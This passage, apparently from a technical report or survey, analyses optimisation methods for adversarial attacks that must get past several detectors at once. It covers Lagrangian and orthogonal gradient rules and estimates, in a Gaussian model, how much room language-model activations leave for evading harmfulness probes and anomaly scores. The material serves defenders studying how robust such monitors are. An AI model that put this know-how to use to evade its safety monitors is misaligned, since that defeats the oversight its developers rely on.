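The simplest scheme is to use a fixed weight. *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) shows that this can work badly even on a small problem. The researchers trained a classifier that had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%, and they tried 20 penalty weights spread over six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average between about 50% and 54%, and the six largest raised it to 75% or more. The researchers concede that a finer search might find a weight between 1 and 2.15 that gives 70%, but each trial requires a full training run. In another of their examples, where the network could use at most half of its parameters, a systematic search took seven runs.

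One attack takes far less compute than one training run, but the tester has to attack many inputs, and a weight that suits one input may not suit the next. Rony, Granger and colleagues (2020) note in *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* that the best penalty weight for attacking image classifiers varies by orders of magnitude between images and between models. A tester who tunes one weight on a few images and applies it to a thousand may be running a weak attack on most of them. Searching for a separate weight for each image avoids this, but requires repeating the whole attack several times per image.

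Another option is to rescale the terms so that none dominates. *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) surveys several ways to do this. The most direct, DB-MTL, scales every gradient to the same length at every step. That undoes the hundredfold stretch of b, so a weight of 1 works again. With two goals, a small enough step improves both unless their gradients point in exactly opposite directions, because the sum of two equally long vectors bisects the angle between them.

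The guarantee no longer holds with three goals, as in an attack on a probe and an anomaly score. Suppose the forbidden outcome and the probe's score both improve along (1, 0), and the anomaly score improves along (−0.8, 0.6). The sum of the three gradients is (1.2, 0.6). A step along that sum changes the anomaly score's goal by −0.96 + 0.36 = −0.6, so that goal gets worse even though every gradient has length 1.

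Another method takes the logarithm of each loss. It uses less compute, because the optimiser runs one backward pass through the network per step instead of one per goal. The losses' units also don't matter, since multiplying a loss by 100 only adds a constant to its logarithm. But the method suits hinge terms poorly, because the logarithm of a term falls without limit as the term approaches zero, so most of each update would go toward whichever constraint was nearly met.

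### Trade-offs that a weighted sum cannot reach

Sometimes there is no right weight. Ramirez and colleagues give the example of minimizing cos x, for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x at or below a limit, say 0.5. As x grows, cos x falls and sin x rises, so the best permitted choice is x = π/6, where sin x is 0.5 and cos x is about 0.87.

Minimising the weighted sum cos x + λ sin x doesn't give x = π/6 for any weight λ. If λ is below 1, the minimum is at x = π/2, where sin x is 1 and exceeds the limit. If λ is above 1, the minimum is at x = 0, where sin x is 0 but cos x is 1, its worst value. If λ is 1, both endpoints give a sum of 1, and every point between them gives a higher sum, such as 1.41 at x = π/4.

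Plotting cos x against sin x for every x shows why. The plot is a quarter circle that bulges away from the origin, and minimising a weighted sum is like sliding a straight line towards the origin until it is about to leave the curve. When the curve bulges outwards, the line always last touches it at an end, but when the curve bulges inwards, changing the weights tilts the line so that it can last touch the curve at any chosen point. A tester cannot easily check which shape applies to a given attack, because drawing the curve means solving the constrained problem many times.

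The example puts the weight on sin x itself, however, and a hinge term puts it on the excess over the limit. Ramirez and colleagues exempt penalties of the second kind from their criticism, and the example bears them out. Minimising

cos x + λ · max(sin x − 0.5, 0)

gives x = π/6 for every λ above 1.73. Instead of one correct weight that doesn't exist, there is an unlimited range of correct weights.

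This is a strong reason to use hinge terms, but it concerns the lowest point of the loss, which gradient descent may never reach. For example, the loss is lowest at x = π/6 for both λ = 2 and λ = 10. If the search starts at x = 1.3 with λ = 2, the loss slopes down towards π/2, and the search ends there, violating the limit. With λ = 10, the loss slopes the other way from the same starting point, and the search reaches π/6.

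Another way to reach the missing points is to minimise the largest weighted term instead of the sum, which is called Tchebycheff scalarisation. The larger of cos x and 1.73 sin x is smallest at π/6, where the two are equal. Chen, Lin and colleagues explain that this method can reach every part of the curve, whichever way it curves. The loss has a sharp corner wherever two terms tie for largest, which slows gradient methods, and later versions smooth the corner. Carlini and Wagner's extra class works similarly, since only the largest rival logit counts towards their loss.

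### Weights that grow while a constraint is unmet

Instead of choosing a weight in advance, a tester can let the search adjust it. In the Lagrangian method the weight, now called a multiplier, usually starts at zero and changes after every step. For the probe, the update is

λ₁ ← max(λ₁ + η · (s − τ), 0)

where η is a step size. If the probe's score is 0.5 above its threshold and η is 0.1, the multiplier rises by 0.05. It continues to rise until the score comes down, then shrinks once the score is below the threshold.

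The tester still has to choose η, but this is easier because η affects how quickly the search settles without changing the problem. On the 70% task, Ramirez and colleagues reused their 20 values as step sizes, and 15 of them reached the target. The resulting classifier was 84% accurate, compared with 74% for the fixed weight that came closest to the target. The multiplier updates added about 5% to the time of each run.

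The method has its own flaw, oscillation, which *How We Can Make Machine Learning Algorithms Tunable* (Degrave and Korshunova, 2021) explains. By the time the constraint holds, the multiplier has grown large, and it takes many steps to shrink. Meanwhile, it pushes the solution further than necessary. When the multiplier reaches zero, the constraint no longer affects the search, so the solution drifts back over the limit and the cycle repeats. On trade-off curves that bulge outwards, the search oscillates around the answer indefinitely.

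Their remedy is damping, which John Platt and Alan Barr introduced in 1988. The search weights the constraint by the multiplier plus an amount proportional to the current violation, so this weight drops as soon as the constraint holds. With enough damping, the method solved the cosine problem at all eight limits that Ramirez and colleagues tried.

The augmented Lagrangian method achieves the same effect by adding a quadratic penalty scaled by ρ. In the textbook version, the multiplier μ becomes max(μ + ρ · v, 0), where v is the constraint violation and is negative when the constraint is satisfied with a margin. With μ = 1 and ρ = 10, a violation of 0.5 raises μ to 6, and a margin of 0.2 lowers it to 0. If the violation isn't shrinking, the method also multiplies ρ by a fixed factor.

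Rony and colleagues found the standard version too slow for attacking images, because it solves a whole minimisation problem between updates. They updated μ at every step instead, which made it spike, so they averaged each new value with earlier ones. On one handwritten digit, this averaging cut the size of the final change to the image from 2.13 to 1.71. Their attack has one constraint, that the image must get the wrong label, but the same update would extend to a probe and an anomaly score with a multiplier for each. The multipliers would also be useful for diagnosis, because, as Ramirez and colleagues point out, one that never stops growing is often a sign that its constraint cannot be met. In an attack, it could equally mean that the search is stuck.

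### Perturbation waste

All these schemes still move the input along a combination of gradients. Bryniarski and colleagues argue against starting from such a combination when attacking detectors, because it can misuse the limited perturbation budget. They call this failure perturbation waste, which occurs when an altered image satisfies one constraint by more than necessary while still violating another.

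The activation (−4, −4) from the previous section is an example of this. It passes the probe by a wide margin, but the anomaly score still flags it. Hinge terms guard against this problem, but they don't correct an imbalance between two constraints that are both still violated.

Bryniarski and colleagues propose two remedies. The first, selective gradient descent, drops the summed loss. Until the classifier assigns the image the target label, each step follows only the classifier's gradient. After that, each step follows only the detector's gradient, and the search returns to the classifier's gradient if the image loses the target label. Because the two gradients are never added, their relative lengths can't make one loss dominate the other, and there is no weight to choose.

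Degrave and Korshunova describe a similar rule for training networks, and warn that each repair to the constraint can undo progress on the main loss. With the vectors a and b, for example, a full step along a gains 1 on the first goal and loses 0.8 on the second. A full step along b then does the same with the goals swapped, so after two steps each goal has gained only 0.2.

The second remedy, orthogonal gradient descent, is meant to prevent this. It chooses between the goals in the same way, but first removes from the step whatever would disturb the other goal. To find that part, subtract some multiple k of b from a, and choose k so that the result is at right angles to b:

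(a − kb) · b = a · b − k‖b‖² = 0, so k = (a · b) / ‖b‖²

The step is therefore

a − (a · b / ‖b‖²) b = (1, 0) + 0.8 · (−0.8, 0.6) = (0.36, 0.48)

The projected vector's inner product with b is −0.288 + 0.288 = 0, so to a first approximation it does not change the detector's score. It still gains 0.36 on the first goal. Making b 100 times longer does not change the projected vector, because dividing by ‖b‖² cancels the extra length.

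Writing the rule with inner products, as here, is safest. Bryniarski and colleagues use a projection symbol that, under the most common convention, would give a − (a · b / ‖a‖²) a = (1.8, 0), a longer step along a that harms the second goal even more. Their intention is clear, though, because they describe the result as orthogonal to the other gradient.

Orthogonal steps have drawbacks. Two orthogonal steps, one for each goal, gain 0.36 on both goals, compared with 0.2 for two selective steps. But when a and b are equally long, both pairs move the input in exactly the same direction, so the orthogonal pair needs fewer steps to reach a given gain but uses just as much of the perturbation budget. If a and b point in directly opposite directions, the orthogonal step is zero and the search stalls, while a selective search keeps moving. The rule also removes the overlap between the gradients when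 that overlap is helpful. If b were (0.8, 0.6), a step along a would gain 1 on the first goal and 0.8 on the second, while the orthogonal step, (0.36, −0.48), would gain 0.36 on the first and nothing on the second.

### Four image detectors

Bryniarski and colleagues tried both rules on four published detectors of altered images.

- The Honeypot defence plants patterns in the classifier during training that an attack is likely to stumble on, and flags images whose activations resemble the patterns' signature.
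- Dense Layer Analysis trains a second network on the classifier's activations, using labelled examples of ordinary and altered images. It is the closest of the four to a harmfulness probe.
- The Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector compares the classifier's predictions with those of a second classifier that sees a transformed version of the image.
- The steganalysis detector looks for unusual statistics in the differences between neighbouring pixels.

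The attacks had full white-box access and had to produce a randomly chosen wrong label. The table gives their success rates at a 5% false-positive rate, with each pixel changed by at most 1% of its range.

| Defence | Defenders' own figure | Selective steps | Orthogonal steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | 2% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Dense Layer Analysis | at most 13% | 83% | 37% |
| Sensitivity Inconsistency | at most 9% | 91% | 93% |
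| Steganalysis | 3% | not run | 98.8% |

These increases are very large, and the designers of the first two defences confirmed that the altered images got past their detectors. The steganalysis result is a little less direct, because the researchers rebuilt that detector and replaced its set of classifiers with a small neural network. The increases are also measured against whatever attacks the defenders had tried, so we can't tell how much of the gain a well-tuned weighted sum would have achieved.

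Neither rule works best against every detector. Against Dense Layer Analysis, selective steps succeeded more than twice as often as orthogonal ones, possibly because the two gradients often agreed there and the orthogonal rule removed the part they shared. When the researchers made the detectors much stricter, at a false-positive rate of 50%, orthogonal steps did far better against Honeypot (93% to 51%) and Sensitivity Inconsistency (77% to 49%), while selective steps still did better against Dense Layer Analysis (44% to 16%). With about three times the perturbation budget and a 5% false-positive rate, every attack they ran succeeded at least 99.6% of the time.

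A large perturbation limit also seems to obscure the difference in later work. In *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024) let each pixel change by up to 16/255, six times the limit in the table. Against six detectors that had not yet been trained on such attacks, the average success rates on CIFAR-10 were 85% for selective steps and 84% for orthogonal ones, again at a 5% false-positive rate. Their selective rule is slightly different because its formula adds the two losses together while both constraints are unmet. They attribute conflict between the losses partly to competition for the network's limited capacity, but that applies to training a network. An attacker changes only the input, so the part of their explanation that still applies is that the gradients can point in different directions.

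### What the general methods guarantee

Researchers who train one network on several tasks have developed their own ways to combine conflicting gradients, and two of them are close relatives of the orthogonal rule. PCGrad, the method of Yu and colleagues, uses the same projection, but only when the gradients conflict, so it retains helpful overlap. It also projects both gradients and adds the results, where the orthogonal rule uses one at a time. The multiple-gradient descent algorithm, or MGDA, which Sener and Koltun (2018), in *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization*, adapted to deep networks, looks at every weighted average of the gradients and follows the shortest. For two gradients, the weight on a has a formula:

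α = (b − a) · b / ‖a − b‖², limited to the range from 0 to 1

In the example α is 1.8 / 3.6 = 0.5, and the step is (0.1, 0.3). The next table compares the rules on a and b. Each pair of gains lists the gain for the first goal and then the gain for the second.

| Rule | Step | Gains | Gains if b is 100 times longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, λ = 1 | (0.2, 0.6) | 0.2, 0.2 | −79, 9,920 |
| Selective, first goal unmet | (1, 0) | 1, −0.8 | 1, −80 |
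| Orthogonal, first goal unmet | (0.36, 0.48) | 0.36, 0 | 0.36, 0 |
| MGDA | (0.1, 0.3) | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.35, 0.35 |
| PCGrad | (0.36, 1.08) | 0.36, 0.36 | 0.36, 3,600 |

When a and b are equally long, the weighted sum, MGDA and PCGrad point in the same direction and differ only in step length. Their directions differ when b is longer. PCGrad no longer harms the first goal, but its step is about 60 units long and gains only 0.36 on that goal, so the longer gradient still dominates. MGDA gives both goals the same gain, and its step, (0.35, 0.48), is nearly the same as the orthogonal one.

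MGDA has the most useful guarantee for a single step. For any number of goals, either the step improves every goal or the search has reached a Pareto stationary point, where some weighted average of the gradients is zero and no small step can improve every goal. A Pareto optimal point, where no goal can improve unless another gets worse, is always Pareto stationary, but Sener and Koltun caution that a Pareto stationary point may not be Pareto optimal. For two convex losses and small steps, PCGrad is guaranteed to converge either to the minimum of their sum or to a point where the gradients are exactly opposed.

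Neither method controls which of the many stationary points it stops at. In *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021) point out that the stopping point depends largely on where the search starts, and that it may be excellent on one goal and poor on another. Their method, CAGrad, stays close to the average gradient and, within that limit, picks the direction that maximizes the smallest improvement across the goals. It converges to a stationary point of the average loss. On a toy problem, ordinary gradient descent got stuck from two of five starting points, while CAGrad, MGDA and PCGrad reached the Pareto optimal set from all five.

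Pareto optimality is the wrong target for an attack on detectors, because a detector can still flag a Pareto optimal activation. For example, if the two goals are to lower the probe's score and the Mahalanobis distance, the activation (−4, −4) is Pareto optimal, but the anomaly score flags it. MGDA and PCGrad both stop there because the gradients are exactly opposed. Using hinge terms isn't enough to fix MGDA. Once a constraint is satisfied, its gradient is zero, so the shortest average of the gradients is also zero and the search stops even if the other constraint is unmet. The tester has to leave satisfied constraints out of the calculation at each step, much as the selective rule does.

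## Why is there usually room to satisfy every constraint at once?

If no input meets all of an attack's conditions, no choice of loss weights can make the attack work. An attack tested against a harmfulness probe and an activation anomaly score usually has plenty of room to meet them all, because two detectors restrict only a small part of a space with thousands of dimensions. A simple model shows how much room there is and which properties of real language models could eliminate it.

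### Counting directions

A linear probe's score, w · h + b, does not change when the activation h moves at right angles to w, as *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* points out. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models in that study, has activations with 4,096 entries, so an activation can move in 4,095 mutually perpendicular directions without affecting the score.

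The same study suggests how far activations can move without much effect on a probe's performance. Developers often distil a model, which means training it further on text written by a stronger model. In four models, distillation rotated the activation for a given prompt by roughly 16 to 38 degrees. A probe fitted beforehand still separated safe from unsafe prompts about as well afterwards, with its AUROC changing by at most 0.011.

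Suppose a defender has k linear probes and an attacker wants each to give a particular score. This gives k linear equations in the d entries of the activation vector. If no probe's weights are a linear combination of the others', the equations have solutions for any choice of scores, and the solutions form a flat space of d − k dimensions. With ten probes and 4,096 entries, that space has 4,086 dimensions.

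An attacker rarely needs an exact score, though. A threshold is an inequality, so it removes the activations on one side of a boundary, and the remaining region still has all 4,096 dimensions. A detector must also keep false alarms low, which limits how much it can remove. If each of ten probes wrongly flags 1% of ordinary inputs, at least 90% of ordinary activations pass all ten, and adding an anomaly score with the same false-positive rate lowers that minimum only to 89%. The permitted region is therefore never empty, but it may not contain an activation that also produces the forbidden outcome.

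Fixing a few directions also requires moving only a short distance. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) derive a formula for the expected squared distance between a random image, with pixel values from 0 to 1, and a region that lacks some of the space's dimensions but is wide in the rest. Each missing dimension adds about 1/6. A region that fixes two directions is therefore about 1/3 away in squared distance, compared with 512 between two random CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 values each.

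A single perturbation can satisfy many conditions at once on a real image classifier. *Multi-attacks* (Fort, 2023) searched for one perturbation that, when added to many different images, would give each its own randomly chosen label. The classifier had 1,000 labels and took images of 150,528 values. For batches of up to about 160 images, the search succeeded on every image. The chance of matching 160 labels at random is one in 10⁴⁸⁰. Higher resolution allowed more conditions, and averaging several networks allowed fewer. The perturbations were larger than the usual limit of 8 steps out of 255, so the experiment shows how much room there is in total but not how much there is within a tight perturbation budget.

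### A Gaussian model with 4,096 coordinates

The anomaly score needs a different calculation, because the Mahalanobis distance responds to movement in every direction. The question is how strongly it responds. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, use a form of the distance that makes this easy to see:

D² = y₁²/λ₁ + y₂²/λ₂ + … + y_d²/λ_d

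The axes here are the principal components, which are uncorrelated directions ordered by how much ordinary activations vary along them. The number yᵢ is the activation's position along component i, measured from the mean, and λᵢ is the variance along it. Dividing each yᵢ by its standard deviation gives whitened coordinates zᵢ, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on ordinary inputs, and the formula becomes a plain sum of squares:

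D² = z₁² + z₂² + … + z_d²

Each square averages 1, so with 4,096 coordinates D² averages 4,096. If the coordinates are Gaussian, each square has a variance of 2, and the standard deviation of D² is √(2 × 4,096), or about 90.5. A threshold near 4,310 flags 1% of ordinary inputs. Nearly all ordinary activations are therefore at a distance of 62 to 66 from the centre. They form a thin shell with almost nothing in the middle, unlike the two-dimensional cloud in the earlier examples.

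Shifting an average activation by 4 along one direction raises D² by 4² = 16, to 4,112. This increase is small compared with the standard deviation of 90.5, so the anomaly score flags only 1.6% of activations shifted this way, up from 1% of unshifted ones. A probe with its weights along that direction and the same 1% false-positive rate flags 95% of the shifted activations.

The average activation has to move √(4,310 − 4,096), or about 14.6, in directions that don't affect the probe's output before it reaches the anomaly score's threshold. At that point, about half of the shifted activations still score below the threshold.

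An attacker with white-box access has more room than this, because moving the activation towards the centre lowers D². Shrinking every coordinate by 1% moves the activation by only 0.64 but lowers D² by about 82, enough to offset a shift of 9 in another direction. A defender could limit this by also flagging activations with an unusually low D.

### The same model with 15 coordinates

The defender could instead compute the score from only a few coordinates, such as 15. D² then averages 15, and the 1% threshold is about 30.6. A shift of about 3.9 within those coordinates brings the average activation to the threshold. The table compares detectors of four sizes, all with a 1% false-positive rate.

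| Coordinates | Average D² | Threshold for D² | Shift that takes an average point to the threshold | Share flagged after a shift of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 9.2 | 2.7 | 87% |
| 15 | 15 | 30.6 | 3.9 | 48% |
| 256 | 256 | 312 | 7.5 | 5% |
| 4,096 | 4,096 | 4,310 | 14.6 | 1.6% |

The same shift is harder to detect when there are more coordinates. A shift of length δ adds δ² to D² however many coordinates there are, but the ordinary variation in D² grows with the square root of their number. The shift needed to reach the threshold therefore grows roughly with the fourth root of the number of coordinates, so with sixteen times as many, an attacker can shift the activations about twice as far before reaching it.

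Using fewer coordinates can also make an attack harder to detect, because a D² score built on 15 of them does not change however far the activation moves in the other 4,081 directions. Suppose an attack shifts the activation by 14.6, spread evenly over all 4,096 coordinates. For the average activation, the full score reaches its threshold. The 15-coordinate score rises by only about 0.8, while its standard deviation on ordinary inputs is 5.5. The small score is better only if the defender has picked directions that the attack cannot avoid.

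### Can a real input produce the activation?

So far the attacker has been free to put the activation anywhere. In practice, a real input has to produce that activation, the behaviour must not depend on the direction the probe measures, and a search has to find the input. Counting dimensions doesn't show that any of these conditions holds.

For images, it is often easy to produce a chosen activation because pixel values are nearly continuous. The feature matching by Sabour and colleagues moved an image's activation most of the way to a chosen target with changes that viewers could hardly see. Text, by contrast, comes in whole tokens, so there are only finitely many prompts of a given length. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) shows that, with probability 1, no two different prompts give the same activation. An exact match would keep every detector reading that layer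 from firing, but someone who can only change the prompt therefore cannot produce one.

In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) extend this result to activation steering, in which researchers change a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations. They prove that almost surely no prompt reproduces a steered activation exactly. They also tried to recover prompts from activations in three small models by testing every token in the vocabulary at each position. This worked on ordinary activations but failed at the first token on steered ones. The prompt whose activations came nearest was usually the original, unsteered one. Changing a model's behaviour by steering therefore doesn't show that a prompt could produce the same change.

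But the theorem is about exact matches, and a threshold allows any activation within a region. Mishra and colleagues leave it to future work to find out how close a prompt can get to a given activation. A rough count suggests the answer depends on how many directions must match. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ prompts of 100 tokens. If their activations were spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions, there would be only about 1.3 distinct values per dimension, so most points would have no prompt nearby. Over 15 dimensions, there would be about 10³¹ values per dimension. Real activations are not spread evenly, but the difference is so large that a prompt could plausibly meet a handful of conditions without coming close to any particular activation.

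In *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, Fort (2023) compared attacks through activations with attacks through text by counting the bits an attacker controls. In models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, determining one bit of output took 16 to 25 bits of control over the activations. In a small model, a bit supplied through text had the same effect to within a factor of two. But a token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries only about 16 bits, while an activation of 512 numbers stored at 16 bits each carries 8,192. An attacker limited to text therefore controls roughly 500 times fewer bits per token.

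Studies of which outputs a prompt can produce give mixed evidence. *GenCtrl* (2026) estimates the set of outputs that a user can reach through dialogue and finds that users can rarely control current models fully, even on simple tasks. But *What's the Magic Word?* (2023) finds that prompts can produce some outputs that would otherwise be improbable. Neither paper measures which activations a prompt can produce without triggering a detector.

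### Does the behaviour depend on the watched direction?

Spare dimensions don't help if the forbidden outcome itself requires movement along w, the direction the probe measures. The Gaussian model shows how closely the outcome's direction must align with w to cause this problem. Suppose the outcome requires a shift of 4 along a direction v, and the probe flags scores above 2.33, again 1% of ordinary inputs. The shift raises the probe's score by 4 times the cosine of the angle between v and w. If the score is then above 2.33, the attacker has to add a shift at right angles to v that lowers it to the threshold.

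| Cosine between v and w | Angle | Probe score before correction | Sideways shift needed | Total rise in D² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60° | 2.0 | none | 16 |
| 0.9 | 26° | 3.6 | 2.9 | 25 |
| 0.99 | 8° | 3.96 | 11.6 | 150 |
| 1 | 0° | 4.0 | no shift works | – |

With 4,096 coordinates, the average activation's D² can rise by about 214 before the anomaly score flags it, so all three conditions can be met unless the two directions are within about 7 degrees of each other. The anomaly score catches what the probe misses only within that angle. With 15 coordinates that include v, D² can rise by only 15.6, and the shift of 4 raises it by more than that before any correction.

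Training a probe only finds a direction that separates the labelled examples, so that direction may be far from the one that causes the behaviour. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested whether harmfulness probes detect harm or just the wording that tends to go with it. The probes were trained on seven language models, using one collection of harmful prompts and one of ordinary instructions. Their accuracy was above 98% on new prompts from the same collections, but they missed between 57% and 100% of the prompts in two other harmful collections.

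A classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on the original collections, usually with more than 95% accuracy. The researchers then had a language model rewrite the harmful prompts to keep their grammar but ask for something harmless, such as how to make bread instead of a bomb. The probes flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless versions. After the researchers paraphrased the harmless versions, the probes classified 83% to 100% of them correctly. The probes also responded to alarming words themselves, flagging 40% to 80% of a set of harmless questions that contained them.

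This matters for a joint attack because someone can change the wording of a request without changing what it asks for. If the probe relies on the wording, v and w are far apart and the attacker has plenty of room to satisfy every constraint. Wang and colleagues also asked three of the models directly whether a prompt was safe. The models were right at least 96.5% of the time, much better than the probes, so the relevant information was available but the probes did not use it.

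The training data probably explains part of the failure. The harmful and harmless prompts came from different collections with different styles, so a probe could separate them by style alone. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* used training data in which the same alarming words appear in both harmful and harmless prompts. Its probes beat the best text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 AUROC on held-out kinds of prompt from that set. On an independent set, the margin was 0.03 to 0.20, depending on the model, so part of the advantage was specific to the first set.

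Probes for other properties can also pick up more than wording. The probes in *Structured but Silent* (2026) predict which capabilities a request calls for. On 220 queries with deliberately misleading wording, they got the full set of capabilities right about 60% of the time, compared with 39% for a word-counting classifier. But they scored over 92% on ordinary queries, so misleading wording also hurt their accuracy badly.

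Two other studies tried to improve the direction. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, added an instruction to classify the input after the user's message and read the activation there. This raised average AUROC on unfamiliar datasets by up to about 4 points. An instruction with the meaningless labels A and B worked about as well as one that named malicious and benign inputs, and David and Fomin do not claim that the probe reads actual harmfulness. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained probes to detect deception in role-play and tested them in other settings. In one setting, a probe on the full activation had an AUROC of 0.71. A probe restricted to a few well-chosen principal components reached 0.93, but choosing them required labelled examples from that setting. The directions that the original probe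 weighted most heavily seemed to encode details of the role-play scenarios.

Better training can therefore move w closer to the direction that the behaviour depends on. But all of these experiments measure accuracy, not the angle between w and that direction. In the Gaussian model, even a probe whose cosine with that direction is 0.9, which would be very accurate on ordinary tests, leaves the attacker enough room to satisfy every constraint at once.

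### Can a search find the input?

In a space with so many dimensions, gradients rarely conflict by accident. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine typically about 0.016 in magnitude. The conflicting gradients in the earlier example had a cosine of −0.8, which means the two goals depend on some of the same features. When two goals depend on different features, removing the part of one gradient that would interfere with the other leaves the first almost unchanged.

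Researchers have three older explanations for why searches against image classifiers succeed so easily. The simplest is linearity, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues proposed and *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) reviews. If a network is roughly linear near an image, many tiny changes can add up. Suppose the weights have an average size of 0.01 and the attacker moves every pixel value by 0.03, always in the direction that raises the score. Each value then adds 0.0003 to the score, for a total of about 0.9 with 3,072 values and about 45 with 150,528. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out and would change the score by only about 0.1 in the larger image. The search is easy because the gradient gives the right direction for every pixel value.

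Linearity also implies that there are many successful directions. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) prove in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* that if an attack needs only a fraction α of the gain from following the gradient, up to 1/α² mutually perpendicular steps of the same length can each provide it. With α = 0.1, there are up to 100 such directions. On handwritten digits, they found an average of 44 per image against a simple network, and random combinations of these fooled it 99% of the time. Two linear detectors would remove at most two dimensions from the space these directions span.

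The number of directions varied a lot, however. A convolutional network, a type better suited to images, had only 15 on average, and about two of those also fooled a second network. The perturbations were also large, up to 5 in length, while a step along the gradient needed an average length of 1.64 to fool a similar network.

A third explanation, concentration of measure, applies to any classifier, linear or not. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) defines a concentrated space as one where even a set that holds 1% of the probability is a short distance from almost every point. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) summarises the result that, when points are spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, ball or cube, most of them are close to a point in a different class, however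 a classifier divides the space into a few sizeable classes.

The Gaussian model is also concentrated, so for any set with 1% of the probability, at least 99% of all points are within a distance of 4.65 of it, regardless of the number of dimensions. Two random activations, by comparison, are about 90 apart. Suppose 3% of ordinary activations lead to the forbidden outcome and each of two detectors flags 1%. Then at least 1% of activations lead to the forbidden outcome without being flagged, so almost every ordinary activation is close to one the attacker could use.

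This argument depends heavily on the 3%. If a well-trained model produces the forbidden outcome for only one ordinary activation in a million, detectors that flag 1% each could catch every such activation, and the theorem would not guarantee that the attacker can find one that evades them.

Real data may not be concentrated in the required way, either. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, tested this on three sets of photographs and generated images, each at several resolutions. The volume that a class occupied shrank exponentially as the number of pixels grew, whereas the theorems assume that each class is spread fairly smoothly over the space. With the measured volumes, one well-known lower bound on the probability of a successful attack fell below zero, which makes the bound uninformative.

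Attacks still got easier at higher resolution, in the sense that the change needed was less visible. The mean squared change per pixel value needed to fool a robustly trained network on 90% of seed photographs fell more than fivefold between 64 × 64 and 400 × 400 pixels. The total squared change rose about sevenfold, because the larger images have 39 times as many values. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the design of the networks.

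Salvatore and colleagues attribute this more to the networks. They sampled images that a classifier confidently assigned to a class and found that these varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, while natural images of a class vary in only about 20. They argue that a class region with so many dimensions must pass close to almost any image. Each of their samples began as random noise, which already varies in every dimension, so the figure may mainly reflect how little the noise had to change. But across 18 networks, the ones with lower-dimensional regions were also harder to fool, which is consistent with their explanation.

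### Real activations are neither Gaussian nor full-dimensional

The Gaussian calculations are open to a similar objection, but departures from the model don't all favour the defender. If the defender has the correct mean and covariance, the average of D² equals the number of coordinates for any distribution, but the spread around that average depends on the distribution. For example, if the overall length of the whitened activation varies by 5% from one input to the next, the standard deviation of D² rises from 90 to about 420. The 1% threshold then rises to about 5,100, and the shift needed to reach it grows from 14.6 to about 32.

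Kamoi and Kobayashi studied how the Mahalanobis score of Lee and colleagues works on real image features. They argue that the classes are unlikely to share a single covariance, because they spread out from the centre in different directions, and they traced the score's success to directions that the classifier hardly uses. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, the first 9 of 512 principal components classified images with 94% accuracy, compared with 21% for the other 503. But the other 503 were better at detecting unfamiliar images, with an AUROC of 0.94 compared with 0.88 for the first 9.

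In that network, the classifier and the anomaly score therefore depend on largely different directions, which leaves an attacker room to satisfy both. The label depends mostly on high-variance components, where λᵢ is large and a given movement adds little to D². An attack optimised without the detector tends to disturb the low-variance components too, but a joint loss penalises those disturbances.

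The more serious objection is that real inputs may be able to move the activation in only r directions, in which case k exact conditions leave r − k dimensions, not d − k. Image attacks partly escape this limit because the altered image doesn't have to be natural, but an anomaly score is meant to detect departures from the natural range. In language models, there is a hint that the number of relevant directions may be small. Yoo and Skapars could separate deceptive from honest answers using only the first 100 principal components, and the selections that carried over best to new settings used between 8 and 15. If a forbidden outcome also depends on so few directions, and the defender can find them, the row for 15 coordinates is a better guide than the row for 4,096.

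## Is detecting an attack easier than resisting it?

Detecting an attack may be easier than resisting it, but the difference is smaller than it looks. A classifier that resists attacks has to label every altered input correctly, while a detector only has to flag it. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) proves that anyone with a system that detects attacks up to a distance ε could build one that correctly classifies attacks up to ε/2. The new system might be too slow to be practical, but it would need no extra training data.

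### Robustness with and without a reject option

A plain classifier gives every input a label. Tramèr uses "detector" to mean a complete classifier that can also reject an input, which is written as the output ⊥. Both face an attacker who starts from an ordinary input x with correct label y and replaces it with some x̂ that is at most ε from x under an agreed distance d.

A plain classifier f fails on x if

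f(x̂) ≠ y for some x̂ with d(x, x̂) ≤ ε

and its robust risk at distance ε is the share of ordinary inputs on which it fails. A detector fails on x if

f(x) ≠ y, or f(x̂) is neither y nor ⊥ for some x̂ with d(x, x̂) ≤ ε

and its share of failures is the robust risk with detection. Rejecting an altered input is free, but rejecting an unaltered one is an error, since otherwise a detector that rejected everything would score perfectly. Subtracting either risk from 100% gives the corresponding robust accuracy.

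### Turning a detector into a classifier

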